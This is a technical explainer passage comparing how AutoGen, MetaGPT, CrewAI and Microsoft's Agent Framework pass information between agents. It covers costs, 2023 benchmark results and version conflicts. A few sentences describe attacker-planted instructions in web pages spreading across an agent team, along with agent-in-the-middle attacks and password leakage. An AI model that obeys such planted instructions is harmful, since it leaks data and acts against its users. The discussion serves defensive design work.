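# How multi-agent frameworks such as AutoGen, CrewAI and MetaGPT share information between AI agents, and the risks of that sharing

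## What agents share and why it matters

Multi-agent frameworks such as AutoGen, CrewAI and MetaGPT are software libraries for building programs in which several AI agents work on one task. A developer describes the agents, such as a planner, a programmer and a tester. The framework creates them, carries messages between them and selects which one acts next. Every framework needs rules for how much of one agent's work the others can read, and these rules can affect both the quality of the result and the security of confidential material.

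### Agents and their context

In this field, an agent is a language model with a role, instructions and often tools, which a program calls repeatedly to work on a task. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes agents more briefly in *Effective context engineering for AI agents* as language models "autonomously using tools in a loop". In this loop, the program sends text to the model, and the reply contains either an answer or a request to use a tool, such as running a file of code. The program carries out the request, adds the result to the text and calls the model again.

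*Survey of LLM Agent Communication with MCP* (Sarkar and Sarkar, 2025) divides an agent into a model, a memory, a planning component and tools. Anything the other parts store or fetch can influence the model's next reply only if it is included in the text of the next call to the model.

An agent's context is everything the model receives for one call, including its instructions, tool descriptions, documents, tool results and earlier messages. Some researchers use the word more broadly. *Context Engineering 2.0* (Hua, Ye and colleagues, 2025), for example, includes any information that characterises the user, the application and their surroundings. The narrow sense is the useful one for agent teams, because a fact in a file or in another agent's messages can't affect the model's response until the program puts it into the call.

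According to Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, the interface through which programs call Claude is stateless by default. It keeps nothing between requests, so the developer's program must send the full conversation every time. In the guide's first example, the greeting "Hello, Claude" comes to 12 tokens of input (tokens are the word fragments in which a model processes text). To continue the conversation, the program sends the greeting again with Claude's reply and a new question, which brings the input to 30 tokens. With a newer option, still in beta, the interface stores the conversation and the program sends only what is new, but the model still depends on that stored record.

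The framework assembles a separate context for each call to a model, so an agent has no information about another agent's work unless the framework copies it into that context. This is true even when both agents run on the same model at the same time. Anthropic points out that the earlier replies in a conversation need not have come from Claude, since the developer can write them. A framework can therefore insert one agent's words into another's context as a message from a colleague, a request from the user or even the second agent's own earlier reply.

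### Why developers divided the work

Dividing work among several agents creates a communication problem that a single agent doesn't have. Developers began to accept that drawback in 2023. Wu, Bansal and colleagues (2023) gave three reasons in *AutoGen*. First, chat models such as GPT-4 had become able to use feedback, so one agent could improve its draft in response to another's criticism. Second, the same model behaves differently under different instructions and settings, so a developer can combine a version that writes code with a version that checks it. Third, models could solve complex tasks once someone had broken them into simpler parts, and a conversation between agents seemed a natural way to hand out the parts and combine the results.

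Hong, Zhuge and colleagues (2023) modelled *MetaGPT* on human companies, where established teams follow standard operating procedures that set out who produces each document and what it must contain. The agents work in sequence in five roles: product manager, architect, project manager, engineer and quality-assurance engineer. The researchers chose this design because earlier systems simply chained models together, and when one model made something up, the next treated it as fact. They compared this to the children's game in which a whispered sentence changes as it passes along a row of players.

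Developers also turned to multiple agents because a model accepts a limited amount of text in one call and recalls that text less accurately as it gets longer. A team of agents can process more text in total than any single agent, which Hua and colleagues consider a practical reason why multi-agent systems work.

The three frameworks turned these ideas into software in different ways:

- AutoGen, from Microsoft Research and several universities, has agents cooperate by exchanging messages in a conversation. Microsoft has since put it into maintenance mode, with bug fixes and security patches but no investment in new features, according to VentureBeat's *Microsoft retires AutoGen and debuts Agent Framework to unify and govern*.
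- MetaGPT imitates a software company whose employees hand each other documents. The Chinese firm DeepWisdom is behind it and, as KrASIA's *From MetaGPT to Atoms* reports, uses the same division into roles in its later product MGX.
- CrewAI, which CrewAI's *Introduction* presents as an open-source framework, groups agents with set roles into a "crew" and gives each agent tasks to complete. An outer program, the "flow", can start a crew and make use of its result.

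*An Empirical Study of Agent Developer Practices in AI Agent Frameworks* (2025) also contrasts conversation in AutoGen with structured workflows of roles and tasks in CrewAI and a simulated company project in MetaGPT.

### Four ways of passing information

Suppose three agents, a planner, a programmer and a tester, are building a to-do application. The planner writes a specification in which users can add, tick off and delete tasks, and the list must survive a restart. The programmer asks whether a task may have an empty title, and the planner says no. Later the programmer delivers the code with a note that deletion works. The note is wrong, because when two tasks have the same title, deleting the second removes the first. The programmer has also pasted tool output containing the project's database password into a message.

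The tester's work depends more on what information it receives than on how that information is delivered. Hua and colleagues sort the methods of sharing by delivery: text from one agent pasted into the next agent's prompt, structured messages with fixed fields, or a shared memory that agents write to and read from. Sorting by the information received gives a different list.

Under *broadcast*, every message goes to every agent in the team. In AutoGen's group chat, as Wu and colleagues describe it, a manager component selects the next speaker and then broadcasts that speaker's response to the other agents. The tester reads the specification, the exchange about empty titles, the code, the programmer's note and the password. It has the rule it needs to test the title field, but before running any tests it has also read that deletion works.

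In a *message pool with subscription*, agents publish their outputs to a common store, and a rule limits which outputs each agent receives. Hong and colleagues chose this design for MetaGPT because "[s]haring all information with every agent can lead to information overload." A MetaGPT agent follows the documents that matter to its role and starts work only when all the documents it depends on have arrived. If the tester subscribes to specifications and code, it receives those but not the chat. It learns the rule about empty titles only if the planner later added it to the specification. The password stays out of its context unless the programmer also wrote it into the code.

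A *handoff* passes the work from one agent to the next, with either the full history or a summary. With the full history, the tester reads much the same as it would under broadcast, including the password. With a shorter handoff, what the tester reads depends on what the developer chose to send. CrewAI's *Tasks* describes a setting named "context", in which the developer lists the earlier tasks whose outputs an agent will receive. If the developer lists both planning and programming for the testing task, the tester gets the specification and the code, along with the note if the programmer included it in the output. If the developer lists only programming, the tester may get a program without any statement of what it is for. CrewAI's *Sequential Processes* gives a similar example, in which a researcher, an analyst and a writer work in a fixed order and earlier results guide later tasks.

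With an *isolated context*, the tester sees only its own assignment and material. An orchestrator is the agent or program that assigns work, chooses who acts next and collects results. Here it gives the tester the specification and the finished program and asks for a list of faults. Anthropic describes this arrangement as one way to manage long tasks: a sub-agent starts with a clean context, may work through tens of thousands of tokens, and returns a summary, often of only 1,000 to 2,000 tokens. Our tester has not been told that deletion works, so it has good reason to test deletion and a fair chance of finding the fault. But if the orchestrator leaves out the rule about empty titles, the tester may see the program refuse a task without a title and report this correct behaviour as a bug.

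Developers combine these arrangements. For example, the isolated tester hands off its report to the orchestrator, and a team that broadcasts its discussion can still have one agent work in isolation.

### Facts, independence and exposure

The empty title, the programmer's note and the password stand for three different questions, which discussions of shared context often run together.

Agents can make mistakes because they lack a fact they need, like the tester who reports a false bug. Such failures are hard to notice from inside the team because, as Sarkar and Sarkar observe, no single agent has a complete view of the state of the task. Even when a developer asks for a fact to be shared, the resulting answer may not use it. In a thread on CrewAI's user forum, *Task fails to retain previous tasks' output*, a developer complained that the last task in a sequence often did not use the results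 of earlier ones and made up data, although the developer had listed those tasks as its context. It is unclear from this one complaint whether the fault lay with the framework, the model or the developer's own code.

What agents share affects whether they can judge independently. A second opinion is useful only if it can differ from the first. If the tester reads the programmer's claim that deletion works and repeats it in its report, the team has two approvals but only one check, which may not have been done properly. The tester can read the whole specification and all the code and still judge for itself, but seeing the programmer's verdict on the code threatens that independence. A developer who wants independent review therefore has to give the tester the specification and code without the programmer's conclusions, which is awkward when both arrive in the same message.

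Sharing can give agents information they should not have. A tester agent doesn't need the database password, and every extra context that contains it is another place it can leak from, for example into a bug report that outsiders can read. A web page or document that one agent opens may also contain instructions planted by an attacker, which sharing then spreads to the rest of the team. Sarkar and Sarkar list data leakage and malicious prompts among the security risks of agent communication, along with "agent-in-the-middle" attacks, which target the messages between agents.

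*AI Agents Do Not Fail Alone* (2026) makes a similar separation. It describes coordination as deciding what agents share, what stays private, how one agent interprets another's output and how the team resolves disagreement or uncertainty. The paper also calls for evaluating the full interaction as well as the final answer. Checking only the final answer would miss the problem if the to-do team delivered a faultless application but copied the password into three contexts along the way.

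A change to what an agent sees can have both benefits and drawbacks. If the developer removes all the programmer's messages from the tester's context, the password is safer and the tester can judge the code more independently, but the tester may also lose the rule about empty titles. If the developer adds a more complete specification, the tester gains facts without losing independence. It is hard to assess whether agents should share more or less without knowing which text is being shared and which agent will read it.

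### The claim that restriction works better

Song Tae-Eun wrote in *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) that conventional multi-agent systems such as CrewAI, AutoGen and MetaGPT "maximize information sharing between agents" to improve coordination. Song's own design restricts sharing, on the principle that "intentional information restriction produces more reliable outcomes than unconstrained information sharing".

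Song's main aim was to detect whether a model had memorised the answers to a programming benchmark. Song brought in the frameworks only as a contrast and ran none of them in the experiments, which covered nine benchmark problems and a pilot with three review samples. In the scheme Song had in mind, one agent designs the study and never handles the data, and another produces the raw results. Three analysts then work from those results without reading one another's interpretations, and a final agent reads all three analyses and combines them. Raw data moves freely from one level to the next, and the restriction is on sharing conclusions between analysts.

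Song makes two claims that need different evidence. The first is that the three frameworks maximise sharing, which anyone can check against their papers, documentation and default settings. The second is that restricting sharing is more reliable, meaning that the final output is correct more often and fewer errors made along the way survive into it. To test the second claim, researchers need to give comparable agents the same task, vary how much of each other's text they see, and count the errors.

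Song also drew a stronger conclusion, that restriction is "the necessary condition" for effective verification by language models. This conclusion applies only to agents that check work, for which independence matters most. The sentence about the frameworks applies to all agents, including the planner and the programmer, which read each other's text because the programmer has to build what the planner specified.

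## AutoGen: one conversation that every agent reads

Song's claim that the frameworks maximise sharing fits AutoGen's group chat, where every agent reads every message. But developers can build teams whose agents talk in pairs or in private side conversations, as Wu and colleagues did in several of the examples they published with the framework.

### From automatic replies to group chat

AutoGen is built from "conversable agents", components that each have a role and can exchange messages with other agents. An agent's replies can come from a language model, a person, a tool or a combination of these, so a component that only runs code also counts as an agent. Each agent keeps its own record of the messages it has sent and received. When a model writes the agent's next reply, that record goes into the model's context.

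AutoGen has two ready-made agents. The assistant uses a model to write answers and code. The user proxy acts for the user by asking a person for input, or by running the assistant's code and returning the output.

Under AutoGen's automatic-reply rule, an agent that receives a message replies to the sender unless a stopping condition applies, so the developer has to supply only the opening message. For example, if the user proxy asks for a to-do application, the assistant replies with code. The proxy runs the code and, if it fails, replies with the error message, and the assistant sends a correction. The assistant's default instructions are to write "TERMINATE" when the task is complete, which ends the conversation.

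With two agents, the rule also settles who goes next, since a reply always returns to the sender. A larger team needs another way to assign turns, and AutoGen's group chat adds a manager for this purpose. The manager repeats three steps:

1. It selects an agent to speak.
2. It asks that agent for a response.
3. It broadcasts the response to all the other agents.

If the to-do team works in a group chat, the tester's record collects the other agents' messages before the tester does any work. When the manager selects the tester, its model reads the whole thread in one call, including the database password and the false note about deletion. Researchers later used an AutoGen group chat to test whether agents keep secrets.

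Agents don't share everything, even in a group chat. Each agent's instructions stay out of the thread, and so does the short description of its purpose. According to *GroupChat*, the manual for AG2 (an offshoot of AutoGen that keeps the original group chat), only the manager uses these descriptions by default. To let the agents know who else is in the team, a developer can have the manager send everyone's names and descriptions before the chat starts.

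### How the thread affects whose turn it is

AG2 has four built-in ways to select the next speaker: fixed rotation, random draw, choice by a human, and choice by the manager's own language model, which is the default. Microsoft's standard prompt for the model's choice sets up a role-playing game, lists the available roles, and instructs the model to read the conversation and return only the name of the next role.

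The shared thread therefore influences which agent acts next as well as what it writes. If the programmer wrongly reports that deletion works, the manager's model could treat further testing as unnecessary and never select the tester. Under a fixed rotation, the tester would get its turn whatever the programmer had written.

A group chat becomes hard to control when it has many agents, so AG2 lets developers list which agents may speak after which. In the manual's example, five agents use simple arithmetic to turn the number 3 into 10, and only the multiplying agent or the agent that reports numbers may speak after the adding agent. These limits restrict only who speaks next, so every agent still receives every message.

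Microsoft kept the same basic design when it rewrote AutoGen. In *Selector Group Chat*, participants take turns broadcasting messages to all other members, and a model uses the shared context to choose the next speaker. Developers can stop an agent from speaking twice in a row, narrow the list of candidates or replace the model's choice with their own function.

### The cost of rereading

Each speaker reads the conversation from the beginning, so the amount of reading grows much faster than the conversation. Suppose a chat consists of T messages of m tokens each. The first speaker has no earlier messages to read, the second reads m tokens, the third reads 2m, and the last reads (T − 1)m. The total is:

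m × (0 + 1 + 2 + … + (T − 1)) = mT(T − 1)/2

If each message is 500 tokens long, the agents write 10,000 tokens and read 95,000 over a chat of 20 messages. Over a chat of 40 messages, they write 20,000 and read 390,000, so doubling the length of the chat roughly quadruples the reading.

This calculation leaves out instructions, tool descriptions and the manager. If the manager's model reads the whole thread before choosing each speaker, it reads as much as all the speakers combined, which doubles the totals to 190,000 and 780,000 tokens. A fixed rotation avoids that extra reading. The bill may rise more slowly than the token count, because some model providers charge less for text they have recently processed.

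The formula doesn't include the number of agents. Broadcasting each message to ten agents instead of three creates more copies, but a model reads its agent's copies only when that agent speaks. A 40-message conversation between two agents therefore takes as much reading as a 40-message group chat.

Developers can save more by splitting the conversation into separate chats. AG2 can run one group chat after another, and by default it clears the manager's history in between and passes on only the last message. With two chats of 20 messages, the agents would read 95,000 tokens in the first and 105,000 in the second, where each of the 20 speakers also reads the 500-token message carried over. The total of 200,000 is about half of what they would read in a single chat of 40 messages. But the second chat starts without anything that the last message of the first leaves out, possibly including the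 rule about empty titles.

### What the early tests measured

Wu and colleagues tested group chat in 2023 on 12 tasks they wrote themselves. One task was to calculate how much money a buyer of 200 Apple shares would have made by buying at the lowest price of the past 30 days and selling at the highest, and to save the answer to a file. The four agents in the group were a user proxy, an engineer, a critic and an agent that ran code. The researchers compared this group with a pair of agents, an assistant and a user proxy. They also ran the same four agents with a different prompt for choosing the next speaker, which described that speaker's task instead of setting up a role-playing game.

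| Model and measure | Two agents | Group chat, role-play prompt | Group chat, task prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo: tasks solved | 8 | 9 | 7 |
| GPT-4: tasks solved | 9 | 11 | 8 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo: average model calls | 9.9 | 5.3 | 4 |
| GPT-4: average model calls | 6.8 | 4.5 | 4 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo: failures to stop | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4: failures to stop | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The group chat solved one more task than the pair with GPT-3.5-turbo and two more with GPT-4, which are small differences on 12 tasks. Changing only the prompt for choosing speakers made a larger difference, of two tasks with GPT-3.5-turbo and three with GPT-4. The pair's main weakness was that it often failed to stop talking. With GPT-3.5-turbo it solved eight tasks and failed to stop on nine, so it must have done both on at least five. Wu and colleagues also credited the role-play prompt with needing fewer model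 calls. In their figures, it needed fewer than the pair but more than the task prompt.

This pilot doesn't show whether sharing helped, because both group chats broadcast every message. The two-agent setup differed from them in the number and roles of its agents, as well as in who read what.

The second test concerned OptiGuide, a coding system that answers questions about supply chains, such as what would happen if a supplier stopped shipping to a particular coffee roastery. A Commander agent receives the question and asks a Writer agent for code. The Commander then shows the code to a Safeguard agent, which looks for malicious code and information leaks. If the Safeguard approves, the Commander runs the code and asks the Writer to explain the result. Otherwise, the Commander returns the problem to the Writer.

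Wu and colleagues compared this team with a single agent that both wrote the code and checked its safety. They tested both systems on 100 coding tasks, half of them safe and half unsafe. Each system received an F1 score for identifying unsafe code, which combines the share of its warnings that were correct with the share of unsafe cases it caught. The team's score was 8% higher than the single agent's with GPT-4 and 35% higher with GPT-3.5-turbo.

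The researchers suggested that keeping each agent's memory separate prevents shortcuts and hallucinations. Their result fits that explanation but doesn't establish it, because the Safeguard not only read different material from the single agent but also had different instructions and only one job. A test of sharing would keep the Safeguard the same and vary only whether it saw the Writer's messages along with the code. The agents also weren't completely isolated, since the Commander kept a memory of earlier exchanges with the user and shared it with the others.

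A third experiment came closer to varying an agent's context. In ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in a text-based environment, one agent proposed actions and another carried them out. Wu and colleagues added a third agent that supplied basic facts, for example that you have to pick up an object before you can examine it. It did so at the start and whenever the first agent proposed the same action three times in a row. On 134 tasks with GPT-3.5-turbo, the average success rate rose from 54% to 69%. The researchers chose the facts after studying failed attempts, so the experiment shows that giving an agent a relevant fact at the right time helps, but not whether agents should read more of one another's messages.

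All three experiments used models from 2023, which are far weaker than current ones, so the size of these gains is a poor guide to what the same designs would achieve today.

### Ways to restrict what agents read

The simplest restriction is to use two agents. Wu and colleagues advised developers to consider either a two-agent chat or a group chat first, because both are easy to extend. AutoGen's ready-made assistant and user proxy solved 69.48% of the 5,000 test problems in MATH, a mathematics benchmark, while GPT-4 alone solved 55.18%. The pair could run code, which may explain much of the gain.

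In a nested chat, an agent holds a separate conversation before it replies in the main one. Wu and colleagues built a tutoring system in which a student talks to an assistant. When the assistant can't solve a problem, it pauses and asks a human expert, who works on the question with a second assistant. Only the final message of that conversation goes back to the student's assistant, which then resumes the original chat.

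AutoGen's chess program uses private conversations to check moves. Each player agent proposes a move to a "board agent", which rejects illegal moves until the player finds a legal one. The opponent doesn't see this exchange, only the message the player sends after making the move. When the researchers removed the board agent and only told the players to make legal moves, illegal moves disrupted the game. That comparison supports having a separate checker, but it doesn't show whether keeping the checks private makes a difference.

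Wu and colleagues nevertheless recommended this kind of restriction in 2023. For the chess and OptiGuide examples, they wrote that AutoGen shares relevant information between conversations "in a controlled manner, preventing distraction or hallucination". Song leaves out this part of the design when contrasting AutoGen with restricted sharing.

Later versions of AutoGen added message filters. Microsoft's *Source code for autogen_agentchat.agents._message_filter_agent* describes an experimental wrapper that passes an agent only part of the history, such as all messages from the user or the last message from each earlier agent. Such a filter selects whole messages, so if one message from the programmer contains both the code and the claim that deletion works, the tester gets both or neither.

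Microsoft's *GraphFlow (Workflows)* describes a team for tasks that need strict control over the order in which agents act, with steps that can run in sequence, in parallel or in loops. By default, all messages still go to every agent in the graph, and developers have to add filters to limit what each agent reads. They can easily miss this if they assume that controlling the order of work also controls who reads what.

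### The split and Microsoft's successor

AutoGen split into two lines of development in late 2024. AG2 continued the original design as a fork, a separate copy of the code with its own developers. Microsoft's AutoGen team acknowledged in *Clarification Regarding AutoGen Forks* that there was confusion over the forks and over changes in who could publish the installable packages. AG2's manual still calls the software AutoGen in places, and its examples load a package named "autogen". The distinction matters when reading research because one of the large studies of agent failures includes runs of AG2.

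Microsoft released a redesigned AutoGen, version 0.4, in January 2025. Microsoft's *AutoGen v0.4* explains that users had struggled with the old architecture and with limited ways to debug and intervene. Agents in the new version communicate asynchronously, so one can send a message without waiting for the reply.

In October 2025, Microsoft launched Agent Framework, which includes AutoGen's patterns for coordinating agents (Microsoft, 2025). Microsoft (2026) describes it as the successor to both AutoGen and Semantic Kernel, another Microsoft toolkit for building AI applications. AutoGen remains in maintenance mode. A notice in its code repository describes it as "community managed going forward" and directs new users to Agent Framework.

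Microsoft released version 1.0 of Agent Framework on 3 April 2026 and committed to supporting it long term. For a developer starting now, Agent Framework's rules for sharing information between agents matter more than AutoGen's.

### What agents read in Agent Framework

Group chat works much as before. Microsoft's guide describes a star topology, in which a central orchestrator chooses who speaks. Each agent stores its conversation in its own session, because different types of agent may store conversations in different ways. The orchestrator synchronises the sessions by broadcasting each response to all the other agents, so every agent has the same full history before each turn. Microsoft kept this account of synchronisation after version 1.0.

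In the handoff mode, agents pass control directly to one another, without an orchestrator, but each still broadcasts its responses and any user input it receives to all the others. Microsoft's *A Tour of Handoff Orchestration Pattern* (2026) describes a shop with agents for triage, orders, returns and suspected fraud. The returns agent can pass a case to the fraud agent, but the orders agent cannot. Such rules govern only who may take over next, as Microsoft's guide to handoffs explains, so the fraud agent also receives what the orders agent writes. Microsoft's *Ensure handoff reliability and context preservation* presents this sharing as a strength and tells developers to rely on the shared history instead of summaries compressed by hand.

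Handoff does withhold tool requests and their results, which stay with the agent that made the requests. In the to-do team, the database password would stay in the programmer's context as long as it appeared only in tool output. If the programmer pasted it into an ordinary message, the framework would send it to everyone.

When agents work in a fixed sequence, the developer can set how much each one receives. Microsoft's *Agent Executor* lists three options. The default, "full", passes on the previous agent's input and its response. "Last_agent" passes on only the response, which suits a chain of translators, and "custom" lets the developer write a filter. In a chain of 20 agents that each write a 500-token response, the agents would read a total of 9,500 tokens of earlier responses under "last_agent" and 95,000 under "full".

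Showing a tester fewer messages doesn't always make its check more independent. With the "last_agent" option, a tester that follows the programmer would not see the planner's specification but would still read the programmer's claim that deletion works. A custom filter could restore the specification.

By default, the .NET version of AutoGen labels other agents' messages as user messages before the model reads them. The model could then give another agent's mistaken claim the same weight as a statement from the user.

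Two other arrangements limit what agents share. A main agent can call other agents as tools and give them only the information relevant to their subtask, while it remains responsible for the whole task. In the concurrent mode, several agents work on the same input without reading each other's answers. In Microsoft's example, a researcher, a marketing specialist and a legal reviewer each assess a planned electric bicycle. The framework then collects the answers in a list, or another agent combines them into a summary.

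The concurrent mode closely resembles the part of Song's scheme in which three analysts work separately before another agent compares their conclusions. Microsoft offered this mode by February 2026, the month before Song's paper. Microsoft's *Use concurrent orchestration* advises against it when agents have to build on each other's work, or when there is no clear way to resolve contradictions between their results. For instance, the programmer in the to-do example can't start from the user's request alone if the planner hasn't decided whether a task may have an empty title.

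## MetaGPT: a common message pool with subscriptions

Song's description fits MetaGPT less well than AutoGen's group chat, because subscriptions limit what each MetaGPT agent receives from the common message pool. Hong and colleagues included this filter in 2023 to prevent information overload.

### One request, five roles

Suppose a user asks MetaGPT for the to-do application. The request leads to five pieces of work, each by a different agent:

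1. The *product manager* reads the request and publishes a requirements document, with goals, user stories, an analysis of competing products and a list of requirements. The rule that every task needs a title belongs here.
2. The *architect* subscribes to the requirements document. It publishes a system design that lists the files, data structures and interfaces, with a diagram of how the parts call one another.
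3. The *project manager* works from the requirements and the design, and publishes a task list in which each code file is a separate task.
4. The *engineer* subscribes to the task list and writes the code one file at a time, with the design in its context.
5. The *QA engineer* receives the code, writes tests for it and looks for bugs.

In the Chinese code guide *4.metagpt中的软件公司智能体 (ProjectManager 角色)*, the project manager's instructions also include working out which tasks depend on others, so that the engineer can start with the parts the rest of the program needs.

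According to the official manual, DeepWisdom's *Agent Communication*, every message has a label for the type of action that produced it, such as writing requirements or writing a design. The developer lists the labels each agent should watch for. By default a message is addressed to everyone, but the framework delivers it only to agents watching for its label.

In a copy of the architect's code on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and software, the list has only one entry, for requirements documents. The architect therefore doesn't receive the user's original request, the code or the test results.

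The engineer's list is longer, covering task lists, bug reports and several of the engineer's own outputs (alexanderwu, 2023, the user name of DeepWisdom's chief executive Chenglin Wu). It doesn't include the design. When a task list arrives, the program fetches the matching design from the project folder and adds it to the context for each file. According to a comment in the code, the engineer currently also needs to see other code files, but the goal is to divide the work so clearly that it can write each file without them.

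Each agent keeps checking the pool until the documents it needs have arrived, so the QA engineer stays idle while the others plan. In practice, the order in which documents are produced largely ensures that an agent has what it needs before it starts. A task list normally exists only once there is a design, so one message is enough to start the engineer. The run ends when no agent has a new message to process.

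When the engineer has finished, the program sends the QA engineer a message with no text. A false note that deletion works could not reach the QA engineer in that message, although it could still appear as a comment in the code. Subscriptions filter messages by type, not content, so a password in a code file would still get through.

### How far this answers Song

MetaGPT does make a lot of information available. Hong and colleagues describe a pool from which any agent can retrieve what it needs without asking another agent and waiting for a reply. Song's description is fair if "sharing" means that an agent could look something up.

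But MetaGPT is designed to limit what enters each agent's context. Hong and colleagues give the example of an architect who needs the product manager's requirements but has little need for the QA engineer's documents. In an appendix, they define information overload as receiving "excessive or irrelevant information" and say its importance depends on the application.

They filtered messages for relevance, whereas Song wants to keep reviewers from influencing one another. A developer could still build Song's scheme in MetaGPT by subscribing three analysts to the raw results but not to one another's analyses, and subscribing a final agent to all three analyses. MetaGPT's standard software team doesn't do this, because it has one agent in each role, and each agent builds on the previous one's work.

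### Documents instead of dialogue

Hong and colleagues chose documents partly to avoid the distortion they had compared to the whispering game. They also complained that role-playing agents waste messages on small talk, such as asking whether a colleague has had lunch. Fixed sections in a document make it clear what the writer should supply and where the reader can find it. The product manager can also publish the document once instead of explaining the requirements separately to the architect and the engineer.

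The MetaGPT paper mainly compares its system with ChatDev, another system from 2023 that imitates a software company. Meiklejohn (2026), in *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 3*, describes ChatDev as a chain of two-agent chats, first about design, then coding, then testing. In each chat, one agent gives instructions and the other carries them out. The chat ends after ten rounds, or after two rounds in a row without changes. The next phase receives only the solution, not the full conversation.

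ChatDev therefore limits sharing too. One clear advantage of its chats over documents is that the assistant can ask questions before answering. A programmer in ChatDev could ask whether a task may have an empty title. MetaGPT's architect can only note the question under a heading for anything unclear, and the standard sequence has no step for the product manager to reply.

A fixed format doesn't guarantee that the content is right. In Hong and colleagues' worked example, the user asks for a program for drawing images, but the requirements document describes a colour meter, which displays the colour values of whatever is under the mouse pointer. The architect designs a colour meter and notes that the requirement is clear, and the engineer writes a button for choosing colours. Hong and colleagues still present the result as a drawing app.

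The researchers may have combined documents from different runs. If the documents all came from one run, the filter would have made the mistake harder to catch, because an architect agent that receives only the requirements document can't compare it with the user's request.

Information can also be lost because the documents have no place for it. DeepWisdom's *Incremental Development* warns that the simulated company doesn't support instructions about how a particular function should work. The company turns requirements into diagrams and the diagrams into code, discarding details that don't fit this process. If a user noticed the deletion bug and asked for the delete function to use a task's number instead of its title, the instruction might never reach the engineer.

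### What the 2023 tests measured

Hong and colleagues tested MetaGPT with GPT-4 on two sets of short programming problems. It solved 85.9% of the 164 problems in HumanEval and 87.7% of the 427 in MBPP on its first attempt at each, the best published results at the time. Single models have since become far stronger, so these figures are dated.

Part of the gain came from running the code. In early versions, agents reviewed code only by reading it and missed errors. The researchers then had the engineer agent write and run tests, and correct its code up to three times if the tests failed. This raised scores by 4.2 percentage points on HumanEval and 5.4 on MBPP.

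Without that step, MetaGPT would have scored about 81.7% on HumanEval. The paper compares MetaGPT with GPT-4 alone, using the 67% score that OpenAI had reported. But when the researchers ran a later version of GPT-4 themselves, it averaged between 72.4% and 81.2%, depending on the prompt and on how they extracted the code from its replies. Comparing these scores with MetaGPT's is rough because the GPT-4 versions may differ, but it suggests that the roles and documents contributed little on these short problems.

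Larger projects are a fairer test of a simulated company. Hong and colleagues collected 70 tasks, such as writing a game or a customer database, and compared MetaGPT with ChatDev on seven of them. People rated how well each program ran, from 1 (complete failure) to 4 (flawless), and counted the corrections it needed.

| Average per task | ChatDev | MetaGPT without running code | MetaGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
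| Executability (1 to 4) | 2.25 | 3.67 | 3.75 |
| Human corrections | 2.5 | 2.25 | 0.83 |
| Lines of code | 77.5 | 194.6 | 251.4 |
| Tokens used | 19,292 | 24,613 | 31,255 |
| Running time (seconds) | 762 | 503 | 541 |

MetaGPT's programs ran better than ChatDev's even when the engineer couldn't test them. But most of the reduction in human corrections came from running the code. The seven tasks are also a small and possibly easy sample. Without code execution, MetaGPT averaged 3.67 for executability on those seven, compared with 3.36 over all 70 tasks.

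The researchers also removed roles from the team to see what each one contributed, using two tasks.

| Roles in the team | Executability | Human corrections | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | 1.0 | 10 | $0.92 |
| Engineer, product manager | 2.0 | 6.5 | $1.06 |
| Engineer, product manager, architect | 2.5 | 4.0 | $1.20 |
| Engineer, product manager, project manager | 2.0 | 3.5 | $1.25 |
| All four | 4.0 | 2.5 | $1.39 |

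The full team did much better than the engineer alone and cost about 50% more. But each added role brings new instructions, more calls to the model and another document, and any of these could explain the improvement. In *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems*, Akhbari (2026) argues that researchers who add or remove parts of a system should state exactly which part changed. Akhbari's scheme classifies MetaGPT's roles as a change to the agents' starting prompts, separate from who can message whom and what the agents store in common.

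Hong and colleagues varied the agents' roles and whether code was run, but not how much the agents shared, so we can't tell from their results whether the common pool helped or whether filtering it helped. A direct test would change only the subscriptions.

The MetaGPT paper's closest test of information sharing was to give the team more information at the start. On five tasks, detailed requests averaging 42 words replaced short ones averaging 13. Executability rose from 3.8 to 4.0, but human corrections also rose, from 1.2 to 1.6. These differences are small, come from only a few tasks, and concern what the user tells the team rather than what the agents tell each other. Researchers later learned more about where such teams go wrong by annotating failed runs of MetaGPT and ChatDev.

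### When a design changes after the engineer has read it

Filtering by type gives the engineer agent a design, but not necessarily the latest one. Meiklejohn objects that "[n]obody tracks causality" in MetaGPT's shared pool, meaning that nobody tracks which version of a document led to which piece of work. Engineers have dealt with this problem for decades in distributed systems, where many computers work on the same data.

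Suppose the architect's first design for the to-do application identifies each task by its title. The engineer reads it and starts writing the delete function. But two tasks can have the same title, so the architect publishes a second design that gives every task a number. The QA engineer reads the second design and writes tests that delete tasks by number. The engineer's code fails these tests, although each agent followed the design it had read.

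MetaGPT's messages don't contain enough information to explain this failure. In DeepWisdom's manual, a message has an identifier, its content, its sender, its recipients and a label for the action that produced it, but no field for the version of the design its sender had read.

Meiklejohn points to Riak, a database that runs on many machines and uses *version vectors*. A version vector is a list of counters, one for each author. Authors raise their own counter when they publish a change and carry over the others from the version they read. With the architect's counter first and the engineer's second, the example looks like this:

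- The first design is (1, 0).
- The engineer's code, based on that design, is (1, 1).
- The second design, which the architect wrote without seeing the code, is (2, 0).

One version includes another if none of its counters is lower. The code has the higher engineer counter and the second design has the higher architect counter, so neither includes the other. A program can detect this conflict by comparing the four counters, without analyzing the content of either document. An agent or a person still has to decide how to resolve it.

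In MetaGPT's basic sequence the problem should be rare, because the architect finishes before the engineer begins. It becomes more likely when agents revise earlier documents. MetaGPT's later code handles some of these cases:

- Since November 2023, the engineer's messages have contained file names instead of the files' contents, so that agents can open the current file.
- The architect's code uses Git, a tool that records changes to files, to find altered requirements and redo the designs that depend on them, as the Chinese code guide *3.metagpt中的软件公司智能体 (Architect 角色)* shows.
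- The engineer rewrites code when the task list behind it changes. If two task lists name the same code file, the program logs a warning about a possible conflict and keeps the later one.

The program also stores the names of the documents each code file depends on, but not their versions. The engineer copies the design into its context when it lists the files to write, so if the design changes halfway through, the remaining files still follow the old one. The engineer also checks for changed task lists but not for changed designs, so a revised design affects the code only after the project manager issues new tasks. Meiklejohn's objection is therefore too broad for the later software, but the problem in the delete function example could still occur.

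*Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, 2026) measured how much harm such conflicts can do, though it didn't test MetaGPT. The researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2, and gave teams of up to five agents sets of 20 related programming tasks. They assigned the tasks in advance for some teams, and let the agents in others discuss and choose their own.

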